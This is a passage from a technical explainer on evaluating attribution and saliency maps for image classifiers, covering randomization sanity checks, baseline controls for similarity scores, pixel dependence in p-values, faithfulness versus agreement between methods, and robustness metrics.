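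Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) make this objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They show that the similarity measures in these tests easily give good scores to uninformative maps if the maps' pixels don't covary. Ranking attribution methods by how far the similarity of their maps falls can therefore reward noisy maps.

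They also argue that maps should stay partly similar when only the upper layers are randomized. The lower layers still produce the same activations, and a strongly active channel will probably contribute a lot whatever the later weights are. For example, if one channel has ten times the activation of another and both get independent, normally distributed weights, the stronger one contributes more 94% of the time. A faithful map of the half-randomized network should still highlight the places where that channel is active.

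Kokhlikyan and colleagues found that their results depended on how the random weights were drawn. They suggest that random weights can make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, in which case some of the fall in similarity would come from added noise.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) changed the task to use images that contain two objects, such as a digit and a shape. It trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. A good map should highlight a different object for each model, which is easier to check than whether a map has "changed enough". Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed. Their maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from the maps of a random model.

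Guided Backpropagation fails on ordinary photographs and passes on these composite images. The paper concludes that whether a method passes depends on the data. One plausible reason is that a typical photograph has a single main object, so a map that outlines it looks much the same for a trained and an untrained network. Using two objects makes it possible to test whether a map shows which object the model relies on, separately from whether it traces outlines. It doesn't show that the maps are right about the details within the object.

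### Controls for a similarity score

A similarity score is easier to interpret beside the score that the same measure gives when the agreement of interest is absent. Each of these controls removes a different kind of agreement:

| Control | Agreement that remains |
| --- | --- |
| Compare one method's map of an image with the other method's map of a different image | Habits that don't depend on the image, such as favouring the centre |
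| Compare both methods' maps of the same image on a network with random weights | The image, the network's architecture and the methods' formulas |
| Replace one map with a blurred blob in the centre | Central position |

The random network is particularly useful for comparing methods. If two methods correlate at 0.90 on the trained network and at 0.88 on a random one, nearly all of their agreement could come from their formulas and the input. Randomizing every layer is best, because otherwise the lower layers keep some of what the network learned.

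Shuffling image pairs requires no extra maps. With 33 images, there are 1,056 ways to pair a map of one image with a map of another. The average score over these pairs is the baseline, and two maps of the same image should score clearly higher.

If both maps favour the centre, one can also estimate the correlation that is left after accounting for it. Write $r_{ab}$ for the correlation between the maps, and $r_{ac}$ and $r_{bc}$ for their correlations with a centre blob. The partial correlation is

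$$\frac{r_{ab} - r_{ac}r_{bc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ac}^2)(1-r_{bc}^2)}}.$$

With $r_{ab}$ = 0.50 and both of the others at 0.70, it is 0.02. Almost nothing remains of what looked like moderate agreement.

This correction can be too strict, because two good maps will both correlate with the blob if the object is in the centre. Bylinskii and colleagues describe the same problem with shuffled AUC, which compares the places where people looked in one image with the places where they looked in others. It gives a centre blob about 0.5, as intended, but it also lowers the scores of models that correctly predict central gaze. The corrected and uncorrected scores together are more informative than either alone.

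It also helps to compare the score with a ceiling. For a sampling method such as LIME, the ceiling is the similarity between two runs on the same input. For gaze, it could be the similarity between the average maps of two halves of the viewers.

### Why p-values per pixel mislead

The usual p-value for a correlation assumes that the data points are independent, but neighbouring pixels in an attribution map are not. Treating each pixel as a separate observation will therefore give very small p-values for correlations that could easily be due to chance.

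The Grad-CAM maps of Stefani and colleagues start as grids of 14 by 14 cells and are enlarged to 448 by 448 pixels. Suppose two such grids have r = 0.10. With 196 cells, the p-value is about 0.16. If we enlarge both grids by copying each cell into a block of 32 by 32 pixels, r stays the same, but the p-value drops to effectively zero because there are now 200,704 "observations", even though the enlargement added no information. Even 196 probably overstates the number of independent observations, since neighbouring cells also resemble each other.

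Blurring has the same effect. Suppose two maps consist of independent random noise, and we blur them with Gaussian filters of widths $s$ and $t$. On a large image with $n$ pixels, their correlation then varies about as much as it would with

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n\,(s^2+t^2)}{4\pi s^2t^2}$$

independent pixels. Wang and Vallejo blurred the human maps with a width of 30 pixels and the models' maps with a width of 60, on images of 1,536 by 1,024 pixels. By this formula, the 1.6 million pixels are worth about 170 independent ones. The standard deviation of r for unrelated maps would be 0.08, where the usual formula gives 0.0008. A correlation of 0.10 on one image would be unremarkable.

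Reporting the mean and standard deviation over images avoids this mistake. For GPT-4o these are 0.515 and 0.117, so with 33 images the standard error of the mean is 0.02. This expresses uncertainty much better, because different images are closer to being independent. But an average that is reliably above zero may still be no higher than the average for shuffled pairs. A permutation test deals with both problems by randomly reassigning the maps to images many times, recomputing the average each time, and counting how often it reaches the observed value.

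### Why agreement doesn't establish faithfulness

Two methods can agree because they make the same mistake. The function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ from the first section is flat above 1, so its gradient there is zero. Add a second feature with a small effect:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1) + 0.1\,x_2.$$

At the input (2, 1), the output is 1.1. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 1, and setting $x_2$ to zero lowers it by 0.1.

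| Method | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0.1 |
| SmoothGrad with little noise | 0 | 0.1 |
| Input × Gradient | 0 | 0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fall in output when the feature is set to zero | 1 | 0.1 |

The top three methods agree perfectly with each other, but only the method that disagrees with them ranks the features correctly by how much the output depends on each one. A majority vote, or a rule that favors what several methods have in common, would pick the wrong feature.

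Checking whether a map is faithful requires testing it against the model. One common measure, fidelity, is the correlation, across random groups of features, between the fall in the model's output when a group is reset to a baseline value and the sum of that group's attribution scores. Resetting one feature at a time in the example gives a fidelity of -1 for the three methods that agree and 1 for Integrated Gradients. However, a half-erased image is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the output may change for that reason rather than because the erased features mattered.

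Agreement with people also doesn't show that a map is faithful. If a network relies on the background, such as the leaf under the butterfly in the first section, a faithful map should match human gaze less closely. Stefani and colleagues say that resembling human gaze doesn't make a model or method better. They also found that agreement between models can differ from agreement with people. A convolutional network and a transformer agreed at r = 0.74 on birds but only 0.22 on X-rays, so the researchers conclude that agreement between models can't stand in for agreement with people.

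### When the model's output changes too

Instability in the model may also cause a low similarity score. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti and colleagues argue that a good attribution method should return a different map if a small alteration changes the model's output. The model's instability therefore counts against the method in tests that ignore the output.

They count an altered input as similar if it is close to the original and its score for the predicted class (the logit, before conversion to a probability) differs from the original's by at most $\delta$. Their robustness score, OSR, is the average distance between the original map and the maps of such inputs, so lower is better. They produce the altered inputs by training a small image generator for each image, using about 1,500 copies of it, rather than by adding noise. They point out that ordinary noise is imprecise. In one example,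 uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the network misclassify about half of the altered images.

They tested eight attribution methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and chest X-rays. For each dataset, they compared a well-trained network with one that had trained for only one or two rounds. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 84% and 57%. An older score, sensitivity, looks for the largest change in the map among nearby training examples. It ranked the methods differently for the good and the bad network:

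| Dataset and method | Rank by sensitivity, well-trained network | Rank by sensitivity, badly trained network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, SmoothGrad | 2nd | 1st |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | Last | 4th |
| X-rays, Guided Backpropagation | 3rd | Last |

OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both networks on every dataset. Kiourti and colleagues take this as a sign that OSR measures the method and not the network.

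The argument is sound, but the experiment doesn't fully implement it. The examples shown use $\delta = 5$. If the other logits stay the same, a fall of 5 lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.40, so the output changes substantially. The printed training penalty also has the wrong sign, since it vanishes only once the logit has fallen by $\delta$ or more. If the code matches the formula, training pushes the generator toward images that change the model's output.

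The stable order could also have a simpler cause. OSR uses the plain distance between maps, so without normalization, a method that returns small numbers looks robust on any network. Sensitivity also uses a plain distance, and its order did change, so scale can't explain everything. Computing OSR on normalized maps would show whether scale contributes to the stable order.

A model's output can stay the same, or nearly the same, while the features it depends on change. In the earlier example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$, all the importance moves to the other feature while the output falls only from 1.01 to 1. Both gradient maps are correct, but OSR would count the change as a weakness of the method.

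A more stable method can also be less faithful. A method that returned the same map for every image, for example, would have a perfect robustness score but explain nothing. In these experiments, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient were less robust and had higher fidelity. Kiourti and colleagues leave open whether this trade-off is general.
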